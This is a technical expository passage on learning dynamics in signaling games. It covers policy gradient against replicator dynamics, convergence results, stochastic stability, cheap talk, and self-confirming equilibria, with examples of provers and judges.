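where the sum runs over the other actions. This is the replicator equation multiplied by s. It describes only the average, and a single learner can still lock into an action by luck. With s = 1, one success with a payoff of 1 would be enough.

Exponential weights, also called Hedge, gives each action a score yₐ and chooses it with probability pₐ proportional to exp(yₐ). Every action's score rises by its payoff uₐ, whether or not the learner chose it, so in continuous time dyₐ/dt = uₐ. The ratio of pₐ to p_b then grows at rate uₐ − u_b, exactly as in the replicator dynamics.

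A language model also computes a score for each possible output and converts the scores to probabilities with the same formula, the softmax. But policy gradient training changes the scores differently. It moves them in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest, which gives

dyₐ/dt = pₐ (uₐ − ū).

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace a weakness of the method to the extra factor pₐ. The softmax already makes the probability of a rare action change slowly, and this factor slows it down again. Suppose a learner has two actions and the better one pays 1 more than the other. If p is the probability of the better action, then

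exponential weights: dp/dt = p(1 − p)

policy gradient: dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

At p = 0.5, policy gradient learns half as fast as exponential weights, and at p = 0.01 it is about fifty times slower. Raising p from 1% to 50% takes 4.6 units of time with exponential weights and 54 with policy gradient. Starting from 0.1%, the times are 6.9 and about 506.

Hennes and colleagues show the effect in matching pennies, where the learner wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, a policy gradient learner has made tails so unlikely that it takes a long time to return to it. When they added an action that always loses, the learner's regret (how far it fell short of the best fixed action) grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the regret of exponential weights stayed constant.

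Their remedy, neural replicator dynamics, removes the extra factor by updating the scores directly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that one can also recover the replicator equation with the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores.

Removing the extra factor makes updates noisier when the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. To estimate the payoffs of all actions without bias, the learner has to divide that payoff by the action's probability. If the action had a probability of 1%, its payoff is multiplied by 100. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the extra factor in policy gradient cancels this correction, while neural replicator dynamics keeps it.

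In a Lewis signaling game, policy gradient learners who follow exact expected payoffs also never lower the average payoff W, because the sender and receiver climb the same function. They can still stop at partial pooling, and if they have nearly abandoned a useful signal, they take much longer than replicator learners to start using it again.

### Which equilibria attract gradient learners

When interests differ, the learners have no shared payoff to increase. The receiver's incentives also depend on what each signal currently reveals, so they can change sharply when the sender's strategy changes. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, ask which equilibria gradient-based learners reach under these conditions.

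Let q be the strategies of both players, and let g(q) list how much each signal or act would gain or lose compared with a reference choice. Learners shift probability toward choices with higher values of g. To test whether they are moving toward an equilibrium q*, one can multiply each entry of g(q) by the matching entry of q − q* and add the products. If the sum is negative, the incentives at q point toward q* on balance. Global convergence proofs often require the Minty condition, which says that this sum is never positive for any q.

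Sahitaj and colleagues show that even in a very simple game, the players' incentives can on balance point away from the honest equilibrium. The sender has one of two equally likely types. It earns 1.5 for sending the signal that belongs to its type and another 1 if the receiver identifies the type, while the receiver earns 1 for identifying it. Honest signaling is therefore always best for the sender. Suppose both types currently send the wrong signal and the receiver has learned to read the signals in reverse. Each type would gain 0.5 by switching to its own signal, but the receiver would lose 1 at each signal by reading it literally. Counting gains as negative and losses as positive, the sum is −0.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 1, a net loss from moving toward honesty. Learners can still reach the honest equilibrium, because the receiver's incentives reverse once the sender becomes honest.

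Sahitaj and colleagues therefore look only at the neighborhood of an equilibrium, using a condition called variational stability, which requires the sum to be negative at every other point close enough to q*. Their main theorem is that when every signal is in use, an equilibrium is variationally stable if and only if it is strict. Their games have as many signals as types, so a strict equilibrium that uses every signal must be separating. Combined with earlier theorems, the result implies that two families of algorithms, online mirror descent and dual averaging, converge to such an equilibrium if they start close enough to it. The strategies themselves converge, not just their averages over time. Exponential weights are a special case of both families.

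The theorem also comes with a distance. Let d be the sum of all absolute differences between the probabilities in q and q*, and let δ be the smallest loss from any single deviation at q*. At distance d, the losses at q* contribute a pull toward the equilibrium of at least δd/2. The incentives at q differ from those at q*, but this can weaken the pull by at most Ld². The pull therefore wins whenever

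d < δ/(2L).

L is the larger of two numbers. The first is the most that the receiver's choice of act can change the sender's payoff. The second is twice the most that this choice can change the receiver's own payoff, divided by the probability of the rarest type.

For the two-state Lewis game with equally likely states, δ is 1 and L is 4, which gives a radius of 1/8. If the sender and receiver err at the same rate, regardless of the state or signal, the guarantee holds for error rates below 1/64, or 1.6%. If one state occurs only 10% of the time, the limit falls to 0.3%. These limits are very cautious, since each signaling system attracts half of all starting points in the simplified equal-probability game described earlier.

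The theorem still allows gradient learners to reach some equilibria that are not strict. In continuous time, exponential weights follow the replicator dynamics, which can take learners to the square of partial pooling equilibria and leave them there. These equilibria fail the theorem's test because each one has other equilibria right next to it, where no player has an incentive to change strategy.

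For one class of games, Sahitaj and colleagues also prove convergence from every starting point. They call these honest-signaling games and define them by two assumptions:

- If the receiver knows the type and sees that type's own signal, it has a single best act.
- Each type's worst payoff from its own signal is higher than its best payoff from any other signal, whatever the receiver does.

The honest separating equilibrium is then the only equilibrium. It is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium, a broader concept that allows the players' choices to be correlated. Many learning algorithms ensure that in the long run no player would have gained by switching to a single fixed choice. Average play under these algorithms approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, so here it must approach the honest equilibrium.

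The second assumption is strong enough to exclude the earlier example where faking a derivation lowers a prover's payoff by more than 1, even though honest signaling is an equilibrium there. The example violates the assumption because a prover with a correct answer would rather send a summary that the judge accepts than a derivation that the judge rejects. The example also allows pooling, which the assumption rules out.

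### Experiments with four algorithms

Sahitaj and colleagues also ran four learning algorithms on seven families of games with two types, two signals and two acts. Projected gradient ascent adds a multiple of the payoffs to the probabilities and moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. Mirror ascent uses exponential weights. Optimistic mirror ascent adds a step computed as if the latest payoffs were about to repeat. These three algorithms receive exact expected payoffs. The fourth, proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns from batches of 512 sampled plays. It is a policy gradient method that developers also use to train language models.

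Each algorithm had 50 runs from random starting points and another 50 from points near a chosen equilibrium. A run counted as successful if it ended within 0.01 of one of the target equilibria. Five of the families have at least one strict separating equilibrium or a unique pooling equilibrium, and there every run succeeded except one PPO run. The other two families gave different results:

| Game and starting points | Gradient ascent | Mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
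|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pooling equilibria, random starts | 82% | 82% | 84% | 98% |
| Several pooling equilibria, nearby starts | 56% | 52% | 48% | 88% |
| Only a hybrid equilibrium, random starts | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Only a hybrid equilibrium, nearby starts | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Two of the five successful families have more than one strict equilibrium. One is a version of Spence's job-market game, with both a separating and a pooling equilibrium. The other has two separating equilibria, which give the sender payoffs of 4 and 2. All four algorithms used the same starting points, and Sahitaj and colleagues conclude that the starting point, not the algorithm, determined which equilibrium a run reached. They do not report how many runs ended in each equilibrium.

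Near the border between two basins, however, the algorithm can determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose both players earn 2 if they use code 1, 1 if they use code 2, and nothing if their codes don't match. Each player then does better with code 1 whenever the other uses it more than a third of the time. If the sender starts with a 10% chance of using code 1 and the receiver with a 70% chance, the sender at first shifts toward code 1 and the receiver shifts away from it. Under exponential weights in continuous time, the sender's probability rises above one third before the receiver's falls below it, and both end up with code 1. Under plain policy gradient, the sender learns more slowly because its starting probability is low. The receiver's probability falls below one third first, and both end up with code 2.

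In the game with several pooling equilibria, the sender cares only about getting the receiver to choose the act that is best without any information. Suppose the sender mostly uses one signal but occasionally uses the other, and the rare signal does not change which act is best. The receiver then responds to both signals with the same act, so the sender has no reason to drop the rare one. This is an equilibrium, but only equilibria in which the sender always uses the same signal count as successes in the experiment. At least some of the failures near pooling are probably of this kind, whereas Sahitaj and colleagues suggest that some runs got trapped near boundary points that are not equilibria. When the three exact algorithms started near the target, their average final distance from it was only about 0.02.

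The hybrid equilibrium posed a more serious problem. In this game, an established firm faces a competitor. With probability 0.6 the firm is "sane" and can either accommodate the competitor or start a price war. Otherwise it is "crazy" and always starts one. The competitor gains 1 by staying against a sane firm, loses 1 by staying against a crazy one, and gets 0 if it leaves. The sane firm earns 2 by accommodating a competitor that stays, 1 from a price war if the competitor stays, and 4 from a price war if the competitor leaves. In the only equilibrium, the sane firm starts a price war with probability 2/3, and the competitor stays after a price war with probability 2/3.

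If the sane firm starts price wars more often than that, staying becomes profitable for the competitor. As the competitor stays more often, price wars become unprofitable, and the firm starts fewer of them. Leaving then becomes attractive again, which makes price wars profitable, so the incentives push the players around the equilibrium instead of toward it. Gradient ascent, ordinary mirror ascent and PPO never settled, even when they started near the equilibrium. Optimistic mirror ascent reached it in every run, after a median of 70 rounds from random starts and about 40 from nearby ones. Its look-ahead step makes it react sooner to changes in incentives, which can damp the cycle.

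With four types, signals and acts, all the algorithms still found a unique strict separating equilibrium in every run. Optimistic mirror ascent was still the only one that ever reached a hybrid equilibrium, but it became much slower. When it started near the hybrid equilibrium, it needed between 6,033 and 10,630 rounds to reach it. From random starts, half of all runs arrived within 400 rounds, but 18% were still far from the equilibrium after 12,000.

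## Proofs about rare mistakes: stochastic stability, risk dominance and payoff dominance

Learners at a strict equilibrium have no reason to leave it, but they may still make mistakes or try something new. In a finite population, enough of them will eventually do so at the same time to upset any equilibrium. We can calculate what share of its time the population spends at each equilibrium in the long run, and these shares usually don't depend on where it started.

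### Counting mistakes in the stag hunt

The standard example is the stag hunt, in which each of two players either cooperates or plays safe:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Play safe | 3 | 3 |

Joint cooperation and joint safety are both strict equilibria. Joint cooperation is payoff-dominant because it pays both players more. But it is riskier, since a player should cooperate only if the partner does so with probability above 3/4. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. At joint cooperation each player would lose 4 − 3 = 1, and at joint safety each would lose 3 − 0 = 3. The products are 1 and 9, so joint safety is risk-dominant.

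*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies finite populations in which successful strategies spread but players keep switching at random. Suppose 100 players play the stag hunt with one another and choose the best reply to the others' actions. If everyone plays safe, about 75 players must switch by mistake before cooperation becomes the best reply, but if everyone cooperates, about 25 mistakes make the safe action the best reply. When each player errs with a small probability ε, the chance of 75 simultaneous mistakes is roughly proportional to ε⁷⁵ and the chance of 25 to ε²⁵, so the ratio of time spent in the safe equilibrium to time spent cooperating grows like 1/ε⁵⁰ as ε shrinks.

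The safe equilibrium is stochastically stable, meaning that the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as the noise does. Here that share approaches 100%, so cooperation is not stochastically stable. In the infinite populations described earlier, by contrast, mutation is a steady flow that never produces a sudden jump.

H. Peyton Young published a similar theory in the same year. His players respond to a random sample from the record of recent play, so mistakes need only occur close enough together to appear in the same sample. For games with more than two equilibria, the proofs use a tree of paths from all the other equilibria to a given one and add up the mistakes that the paths require. The stochastically stable equilibria are those with the smallest total.

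### Waiting times and other objections

These results describe the very long run. If the 100 players all choose again each period and make a mistake 1% of the time, 25 or more of them make one together about once in 10²⁷ periods. With 10 players, three mistakes are enough, and they coincide about once in 8,800 periods. Ellison (1993) concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that in large populations where anyone may meet anyone, history largely determines what people do.

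He addressed the problem by letting players interact only with their neighbors. Suppose the 100 players stand in a circle and each plays only with the two people next to them. A player with one neighbor who plays safe gets an average of 2 from cooperating and 3 from playing safe. So if two adjacent players play safe by mistake in the same period, both have reason to continue, and their neighbors soon join them. At a 1% error rate, such a pair appears about once in 100 periods, and the safe action then takes about 49 more periods to spread around the circle. If everyone else played safe, two adjacent cooperators would switch to playing safe at once, because each would have one neighbor who plays safe.

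The speed of convergence therefore depends on the shape of the network. In *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, Montanari and Saberi found that play converges slowly on well-connected networks, such as random ones, and quickly on poorly connected ones.

*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) reviews two further objections, both about which equilibrium is selected. Bergin and Lipman showed that the selection depends on how mistakes arise. Suppose the 100 players are more careful when they are doing well, and err with probability ε in the safe equilibrium but only ε⁴ when everyone cooperates. The probability of leaving cooperation is then of order ε¹⁰⁰, while that of leaving safety is of order ε⁷⁵, so cooperation is the stochastically stable equilibrium.

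Kim and Wong showed that adding an action no sensible player would choose can also change the result. Suppose a third action always gives −1 to the player who takes it, but a cooperator who meets that player gets 300. If all 100 players in a population are playing safe and one takes this action by mistake, the average payoff from cooperating rises to 300/99, or about 3.03, and everyone else switches to cooperation. Weidenholzer reports that the selection of risk-dominant equilibria is robust to both objections if players interact locally and the population is large enough.

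Which equilibrium rare mistakes lead to also depends on the learning rule. Suppose each player meets one random partner per period, and everyone then copies whoever earned most. If two players cooperate by mistake and meet, they earn 4 each, and the whole population copies them. Leaving cooperation is much harder, because every one of the 50 pairs must contain a player who errs. Robson and Vega-Redondo proved that imitation with random matching leads to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The prediction that rare mistakes lead to the safe equilibrium therefore applies to players who work out a best reply, but may fail for players who copy the highest earner.

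### Free messages before play

Players who can exchange messages before the stag hunt may escape from the safe equilibrium, even if the messages don't directly affect payoffs and have no prior meaning. The economist Arthur Robson described how in 1990 and called the mechanism the "secret handshake". Suppose the natives all play safe and never use a certain message. A mutant sends it, cooperates with anyone else who sends it, and plays safe with everyone else. The mutant earns 3 against a native, the same as natives earn against each other, but two mutants who meet earn 4 each. Even a very small group of mutants therefore does better than the natives.

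This works only if the natives leave a message unused. Vyrastekova (2002), in *Efficiency versus Risk Dominance in an Evolutionary Model with Cheap Talk*, considers natives who ignore messages but send all of them at random. With k messages, a native gives the handshake by accident with probability 1/k, and the mutant then cooperates and earns 0. The mutant's average payoff against natives falls to 3 − 3/k. If mutants make up a share x of the population, they do better than the natives when

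4x + (1 − x)(3 − 3/k) > 3,

or x > 3/(k + 3).

A single message conveys nothing, so the threshold stays at 75%. It falls to 60% with two messages, 50% with three and 25% with nine. Rare mistakes favor whichever equilibrium is harder to leave, so in this stag hunt they favor cooperation if there are at least four messages. Vyrastekova proves that enough messages always lead to the efficient equilibrium in her model. Two are enough in some games, but others need considerably more.

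The results also depend on which players can send messages. Vyrastekova describes a model by Kim and Sobel in which players adjust one at a time and may keep switching among equally good strategies. If only one side sends messages, play always reaches the outcome that side prefers, provided that outcome is part of a strict equilibrium. Demichelis and Weibull obtained efficient outcomes by assuming that players dislike lying, but only enough to break ties between equal payoffs. Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, showed that their result comes from this tie-breaking assumption and not from small lying costs in general.

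A handshake is also easy to abuse when interests conflict. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, a mutant can give the handshake and then defect. In the stag hunt, a mutant that did this would get 3 instead of 4.

### Costly signals in a market

Senders in a costly signaling game can't easily learn what an unused signal would bring them. *Learning to Signal in Markets* (Nöldeke and Samuelson, 1994) models this problem with sellers of high- and low-quality goods, who choose signals, and buyers, who see the signals and bid. All traders play a best reply to their beliefs, which they sometimes revise based on what happened in the market. Occasionally, a newcomer with different beliefs about unused signals replaces a trader. If a single newcomer can set off a chain of adjustments that moves the market from one outcome to a different equilibrium, the original outcome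 can't be the only one left as such replacements become rare.

The main candidate is the Riley outcome, named after the economist John Riley. It is a separating equilibrium in which low-quality sellers choose the signal that pays them most when buyers know their quality. High-quality sellers choose the signal that pays them most among those that low-quality sellers have no reason to copy. Nöldeke and Samuelson prove that the market ends in the Riley outcome from any starting point under two conditions:

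- High-quality sellers earn more in it than in any other equilibrium.
- Both types strictly prefer their own signal to the other type's signal.

A newcomer can start the move to the Riley outcome by trying the high-quality signal. Buyers see that only a high-quality seller uses it and offer a high price, and other high-quality sellers follow. The reverse move fails because each signal in the Riley outcome comes from only one type. If some sellers leave a signal to try another, buyers have no reason to change the price they offer for the old signal, so the sellers can return to it. In a pooling equilibrium, the price of the shared signal falls when high-quality sellers leave, so returning may no longer be worthwhile for them.

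One of Nöldeke and Samuelson's examples shows how much damage this can do. The entries are what sellers earn after paying for their signal:

| Signal and seller | Buyers pay the low-quality price | Buyers pay the average price | Buyers pay the high-quality price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 0, either type | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Signal 1, low quality | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| Signal 1, high quality | −2 | 1 | 4 |
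| Signal 2, low quality | −8 | −2 | 4 |
| Signal 2, high quality | −6 | 0 | 6 |

If all sellers pool on signal 0, they all earn 5. In the Riley outcome, low-quality sellers send signal 0 and earn 2, while high-quality sellers send signal 1 and earn 4. All sellers therefore prefer pooling. If signal 2 did not exist, pooling would be stable, because no seller can earn more than 4 from signal 1. The Riley outcome would also be stable, and which of the two the sellers reached would depend on history.

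When signal 2 is available, pooling on signal 0 can break down. Suppose high-quality sellers expect the high-quality price for signal 1, but that isn't enough to make them switch. A high-quality newcomer who expects the same price for signal 2 tries it and earns 6. The other high-quality sellers follow, and the price for signal 0 drops to the low-quality level. Low-quality sellers can now earn only 2 there, so they move to signal 2 as well. The price for signal 2 then falls to the average, leaving low-quality sellers with −2 and high-quality sellers with 0. Low-quality sellers return to signal 0 and high-quality sellers switch to signal 1, which is the Riley outcome. The availability of signal 2 has left both types worse off than under pooling, although neither still uses it. No single newcomer can start a similar path back to pooling.

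Nöldeke and Samuelson find that pooling is the only long-run outcome under very strict conditions. If high-quality sellers do better under pooling than in the Riley outcome, the market usually keeps moving between several outcomes.

*Evolutionary Learning in Signalling Games* (Jacobsen, Jensen and Sloth, 1999) extends Young's learning process to a class of signaling games and obtains a sharper prediction. When mistakes are rare, players follow the Riley equilibrium almost all the time if the game has any separating equilibria. If it has none, a single pattern of behavior still prevails, but it may not be an equilibrium. If that pattern is a pooling equilibrium, both types send the signal that would be best for the high type if receivers treated every sender as the low type.

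Rare mistakes don't always favor efficient equilibria when players have private information. In *The Evolution of Conventions under Incomplete Information*, Jensen, Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen (2003) studied a version of Chicken in which each player acts either tough or cautious, and two tough players both lose. The players move at the same time, without signals, and don't know each other's payoffs. In two equilibria, one side is always tough and the other always cautious. In another, players on both sides are tough if they have certain payoffs, so they sometimes clash. If the players are uncertain enough about each other's payoffs, learning with rare mistakes selects the equilibrium with clashes.

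### Small populations with common interests

In Lewis signaling games, rare mistakes lead to perfect communication. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) studies a finite population whose members usually copy whoever is doing best and occasionally change their language at random. A language here is a pair of rules, one for sending signals and one for answering them.

If everyone uses the same imperfect language, some state is never communicated successfully and some signal plays no part in any success. A mutant who uses that signal for that state, as both sender and receiver, loses none of the existing successes. The mutant therefore does at least as well as everyone else, and the others may copy the new language. Each such improvement takes only one mistake, while moving to a worse language takes at least two. Adding up the mistakes shows that exactly the perfect languages are stochastically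 stable, though the population still switches between them occasionally.

This is consistent with the earlier traps for three or more states, which depend on a lasting mixture of strategies. Here mistakes are so rare that imitation makes the population uniform again before the next mistake occurs. We can therefore infer little from this result about a large population that still contains many strategies.

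Biologists often use another model of finite populations, the Moran process. In each step, everyone plays with everyone else, a random individual dies, and a newborn copies a member of the population with probability proportional to that member's fitness. Fitness is 1 − w + wu, where u is an individual's average payoff and w is how much the payoff affects fitness. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage eventually takes over a population of N with probability 1/N.

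At the corner of the partial pooling square, a signaling system can invade. In a population of 10 where fitness depends only on the game (w = 1), a single mutant using that system takes over with a probability of about 16%, compared with 10% for a neutral mutant. According to Huttegger and colleagues, Pawlowitsch proved in 2007 that under weak selection, where w is very small, perfect languages are the only ones that no mutant can replace with a probability above 1/N. Pawlowitsch concluded that finite populations will evolve an optimal language.

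### Small populations with conflicting interests

Small populations can even communicate when no equilibrium allows it. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game with free signals in which the receiver wants to match the state but the sender always prefers the act "high". The sender's payoff comes first:

| State | Receiver acts "high" | Receiver acts "low" |
|---|---|---|
| High (40% of the time) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
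| Low (60% of the time) | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

In every Nash equilibrium, the signals carry no information and the receiver always acts "low". The sender earns 0.48 and the receiver 0.6. Honest signaling would raise these payoffs to 0.88 and 1, but it isn't an equilibrium, because a sender who always claimed the state was high would earn 1.

Individuals in the Moran process play both sender and receiver. If mutations are very rare and w = 1, a small population spends 57% of its time in perfect signaling and only 19% in Nash equilibria. The population tends to move from pooling to honesty, from honesty to deception, and back to pooling once receivers stop listening. Huttegger and colleagues explain that senders gain 0.4 when the population moves from pooling to honesty but only another 0.12 by deceiving honest receivers, so the move to honesty is more likely than the move to deception and the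 population spends more time being honest. The conflict in this game is mild, since senders still get 0.8 when the receiver correctly acts "low". If senders got nothing in that case, as when a judge rejects a prover's wrong answer, they would gain 0.6 by deceiving honest receivers.

Honesty loses its advantage as the population grows. An honest mutant among pooling natives earns no more than they do until there are other honest individuals to meet, so honesty must first spread by luck, whereas a deceiver among honest natives gains from every meeting. With 10 individuals, the honest mutant has about an 18% chance of taking over, and the deceiver about 15%. With 1,000 individuals, the chances are about 2% and 6%. As the population grows, luck has less influence and the Moran process approaches a version of the replicator dynamics, under which no information passes in this game in the long run.

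## Proofs about patient experimenters: which untested beliefs survive

In the models of rare mistakes, players try unused signals by accident. Players may also try them on purpose, to learn how others respond. Whether a false belief about an unused signal can last then depends on who tries the signal and how often.

### Beliefs that play never tests

Suppose a judge takes an unusual kind of argument, say a proof by analogy, as a mark of deceit. Half of the provers always have correct answers and half always have wrong ones. Let the usual kind of argument give both players 0. The unusual kind gives them the following payoffs, with the prover's first:

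| Prover who uses the unusual argument | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| Wrong answer | 1, −1 | −3, 0 |

The judge should accept an answer if the probability that it is correct is above 1/3. A suspicious judge thinks the probability is lower than that when a prover uses the unusual argument, and would reject. Provers therefore avoid the unusual argument, and the judge never sees one that might change its mind. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the payoffs don't support the suspicion, because whatever the judge does, provers with correct answers get 1 more from the unusual argument than provers with wrong answers do.

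The provers may also be mistaken. Suppose the judge would accept the unusual argument, but provers expect a rejection and never try it. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because any prover would gain by deviating, but nothing that happens contradicts anyone's beliefs. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a concept that covers both cases. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens in equilibrium but may be wrong about what would happen if someone deviated. The paper also gives conditions under which self-confirming equilibria have the same outcomes as Nash equilibria. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to one of the theorems stating these conditions and proves a corrected version.

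### How patience can end the suspicion

The payoffs in the table come from *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017). Fudenberg and He first study the game with three players who live forever: a prover with correct answers, a prover with wrong answers, and a judge. In each round, both provers choose a kind of argument, and the judge chooses one response to the unusual kind. The judge then sees what each prover chose, but a prover learns the judge's response only by using the unusual argument.

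Each prover faces a bandit problem, like a gambler at a slot machine with unknown odds. A trial may lower the prover's payoff now but reveal an option that raises it for a long time. The value of a trial depends on the prover's patience δ, the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to one now.

In one numerical case, the provers initially expect the judge to accept with about 48% probability. The judge expects the correct prover to make the unusual argument 25% of the time and the wrong prover to make it 75% of the time, so it gives the argument only a 25% chance of being correct and rejects it. These expectations carry as much weight as four rounds of observation.

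If δ is 0, the provers care only about the current round. The unusual argument would give the correct prover an average payoff of about −0.1 and the wrong one −1.1, so neither ever tries it.

If δ is 0.5, the correct prover tries an unusual argument once, is rejected and gives up. This trial raises the judge's estimate from 25% to 40%, so the judge would accept the next unusual argument. But nobody sends another, and the players are stuck in a self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium.

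If δ is 0.92, the correct prover tries the unusual argument again despite the rejection. The judge accepts, and the prover uses the argument from then on. The wrong prover still never tries it, so it never discovers that it would now gain 1. Fudenberg and He report that in this case the judge eventually accepts whenever δ is at least 0.92.

### Which types experiment most

A sender with several signals to explore does best by always sending the one with the highest Gittins index. This is the highest average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted, that the sender can expect from sending the signal up to some well-chosen stopping point:

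I = max over stopping rules τ of E[Σ βᵗ uₜ] / E[Σ βᵗ]

Both sums run over the rounds before τ, uₜ is the payoff in round t, and β is the discount factor.

Suppose provers think the judge either always accepts or always rejects, with equal probability. A single trial then earns a correct prover 0 on average and a wrong one −1. But provers can stop after the first rejection, so with β = 0.9 the rejection accounts for only 1/11 of the discounted rounds. The index is therefore (10·2 − 2)/11, or about 1.64, for a correct prover and (10·1 − 3)/11, or about 0.64, for a wrong one. As β approaches 1, the index approaches the highest payoff the sender considers possible, so very patient senders keep trying through long runs of bad results.

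With the same beliefs, the correct prover's index for the unusual argument is always 1 higher than the wrong prover's, so the correct prover never stops trying it first. Fudenberg and He generalize this with a condition that depends only on single-round payoffs. A signal is more type-compatible with type A than with type B if it is strictly best for A against every receiver strategy that makes it at least tied for best for B. In the example, wrong provers are willing to use the unusual argument if the judge accepts it at least 75% of the time, and correct provers strictly prefer it at any rate above 50%, so it is more type-compatible with correct provers. *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017) extends the idea beyond signaling games.

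Fudenberg and He prove that this condition holds if and only if, given the same beliefs and patience, the signal has the highest Gittins index for A whenever it has the highest for B. A therefore sends the signal at least as often as B over a lifetime, even though their experiences soon diverge.

Their main model has large populations that meet at random. In each round, a few players leave and newcomers who don't know how others play replace them, so experiments never stop entirely. Fudenberg and He look at the outcomes that remain when lives become very long and players then become very patient. They prove that all such outcomes are Nash equilibria and that receivers' beliefs after an unused signal must satisfy

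p(B)/p(A) ≤ λ(B)/λ(A)

if the signal is more compatible with A and A could gain from it under some response. Here λ gives the types' shares of the population and p the receiver's beliefs after the signal. The signal must not make A seem less likely, relative to B, than before.

In the example, both types are equally common, so the judge must give an unusual argument at least a 50% chance of being correct and therefore accept it. The suspicious equilibrium cannot last, but its replacement is another pooling equilibrium, in which all provers use the unusual argument and the judge accepts everything. Experimentation has corrected a false belief, but the judge still can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

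If only one prover in five has correct answers, the condition requires the judge to believe there is at least a 20% chance that the prover's answer is correct. A judge with that belief can still reject the answer, so the theorem no longer rules out the suspicious equilibrium.

### Comparison with the Intuitive Criterion

Game theorists had earlier tried to exclude such equilibria by asking what a receiver should infer from an unexpected signal. The best-known test is the Intuitive Criterion, introduced by Cho and Kreps in 1987. The receiver first rules out every type that would lose by sending an unused signal, even if it drew the most favorable reasonable response. The test rejects the equilibrium if some remaining type would then be sure to gain by sending that signal.

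The suspicious equilibrium passes the Intuitive Criterion. Provers with wrong answers would gain 1 if the judge accepted, so the judge may keep suspecting them. But patient learning excludes this equilibrium when half of the provers have correct answers.

The Intuitive Criterion can also exclude an equilibrium that the condition on relative likelihoods allows. This happens to the suspicious equilibrium if one prover in five has correct answers and wrong provers would lose 1 even if the judge accepted. Fudenberg and He prove a stronger theorem, which partly addresses this, for equilibria in which receivers have a single best response to each signal in use. In these equilibria, types that could only lose by sending an unused signal try it so rarely, compared with types that could gain, that receivers who see it must assign the losing types a probability of zero. Every equilibrium that meets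 this stronger condition also passes the Intuitive Criterion.

### When players know each other's payoffs

So far, senders have treated every response as possible, even those that would never benefit the receiver. Suppose the judge could also respond to an unusual argument with charity, which always lowers the judge's payoff but gives wrong provers 9 and correct ones 2. If the judge rejected two thirds of the time and showed charity otherwise, wrong provers would gain 1 on average and correct ones would lose 0.67. The unusual argument is then no longer more compatible with correct answers, so the theorem doesn't exclude the suspicious equilibrium.

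Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, discuss a game of this kind in which, for some initial beliefs, the type that is worse for the receiver experiments more, however patient the senders are. But if senders know the receiver's payoffs, they never expect the receiver to act against its own interests. The better type then experiments more, and the suspicious equilibrium disappears. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine had already used knowledge of payoffs to narrow down self-confirming equilibria, but they did not explicitly model how often players experiment.

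When senders know more about receivers' payoffs, more beliefs can also go untested. In another of Fudenberg and He's examples, both types earn 2 from a safe signal. A risky signal could earn one type 5, but only through a response that never benefits the receiver. Otherwise it earns at most 1. Senders who know this never try the risky signal, so receivers can believe anything about who would send it. Senders who don't know it try the signal in the hope of earning 5, and receivers learn which type sends it.

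If players know each other's payoffs, and there is again a single best response to each signal in use, every equilibrium that survives patient learning passes the Intuitive Criterion. Fudenberg and He also give a sufficient condition for survival, which some pooling equilibria meet. In their job-market example, able and less able workers are equally common, all go to college, and all earn a medium wage. Counting the enjoyment of college, able workers get 8 and the others get 7, and no experiment gives either type a reason to switch. Even at the highest wage, a doctorate would give able workers at most 7 and the others at most 5. Skipping college is more compatible with low ability, so employers would pay at most a medium wage to workers who skip it, and both types would get at most 6.

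### Free messages and initial trust

A prover with an unusual argument might add that its answer is correct. Cho and Kreps used imaginary speeches of this kind to motivate the Intuitive Criterion. In Clark and Fudenberg's *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, senders actually make these speeches by attaching a free message to each costly signal.

Clark and Fudenberg assume that senders can claim to belong to any group of types, and that receivers act on such a claim until they have met a sender who made it falsely, which they call initial trust. They also assume that senders play many more rounds than receivers. This fits a job market where firms are the senders, because a firm hires far more often than any one worker changes jobs. Most receivers then meet only experienced senders, who have stopped experimenting and lie only when they benefit from it.

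Clark and Fudenberg prove that, under their assumptions, learning can lead only to justified communication equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each signal has at least one accompanying message to which receivers respond as if the sender must be a type "justified" for that signal. A type is justified for a signal if some mixture of reasonable responses would make that type willing to send it without making any other type strictly prefer to.

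This settles the case where one prover in five has correct answers. An acceptance rate between 50% and 75% would attract only correct provers, and no rate would attract only wrong ones. Only correct provers are therefore justified, so the judge must accept the unusual argument with at least one message. This rules out the suspicious equilibrium. The only other equilibrium outcome is a hybrid in which all correct provers and half of the wrong ones use the unusual argument, and the judge accepts it 75% of the time.

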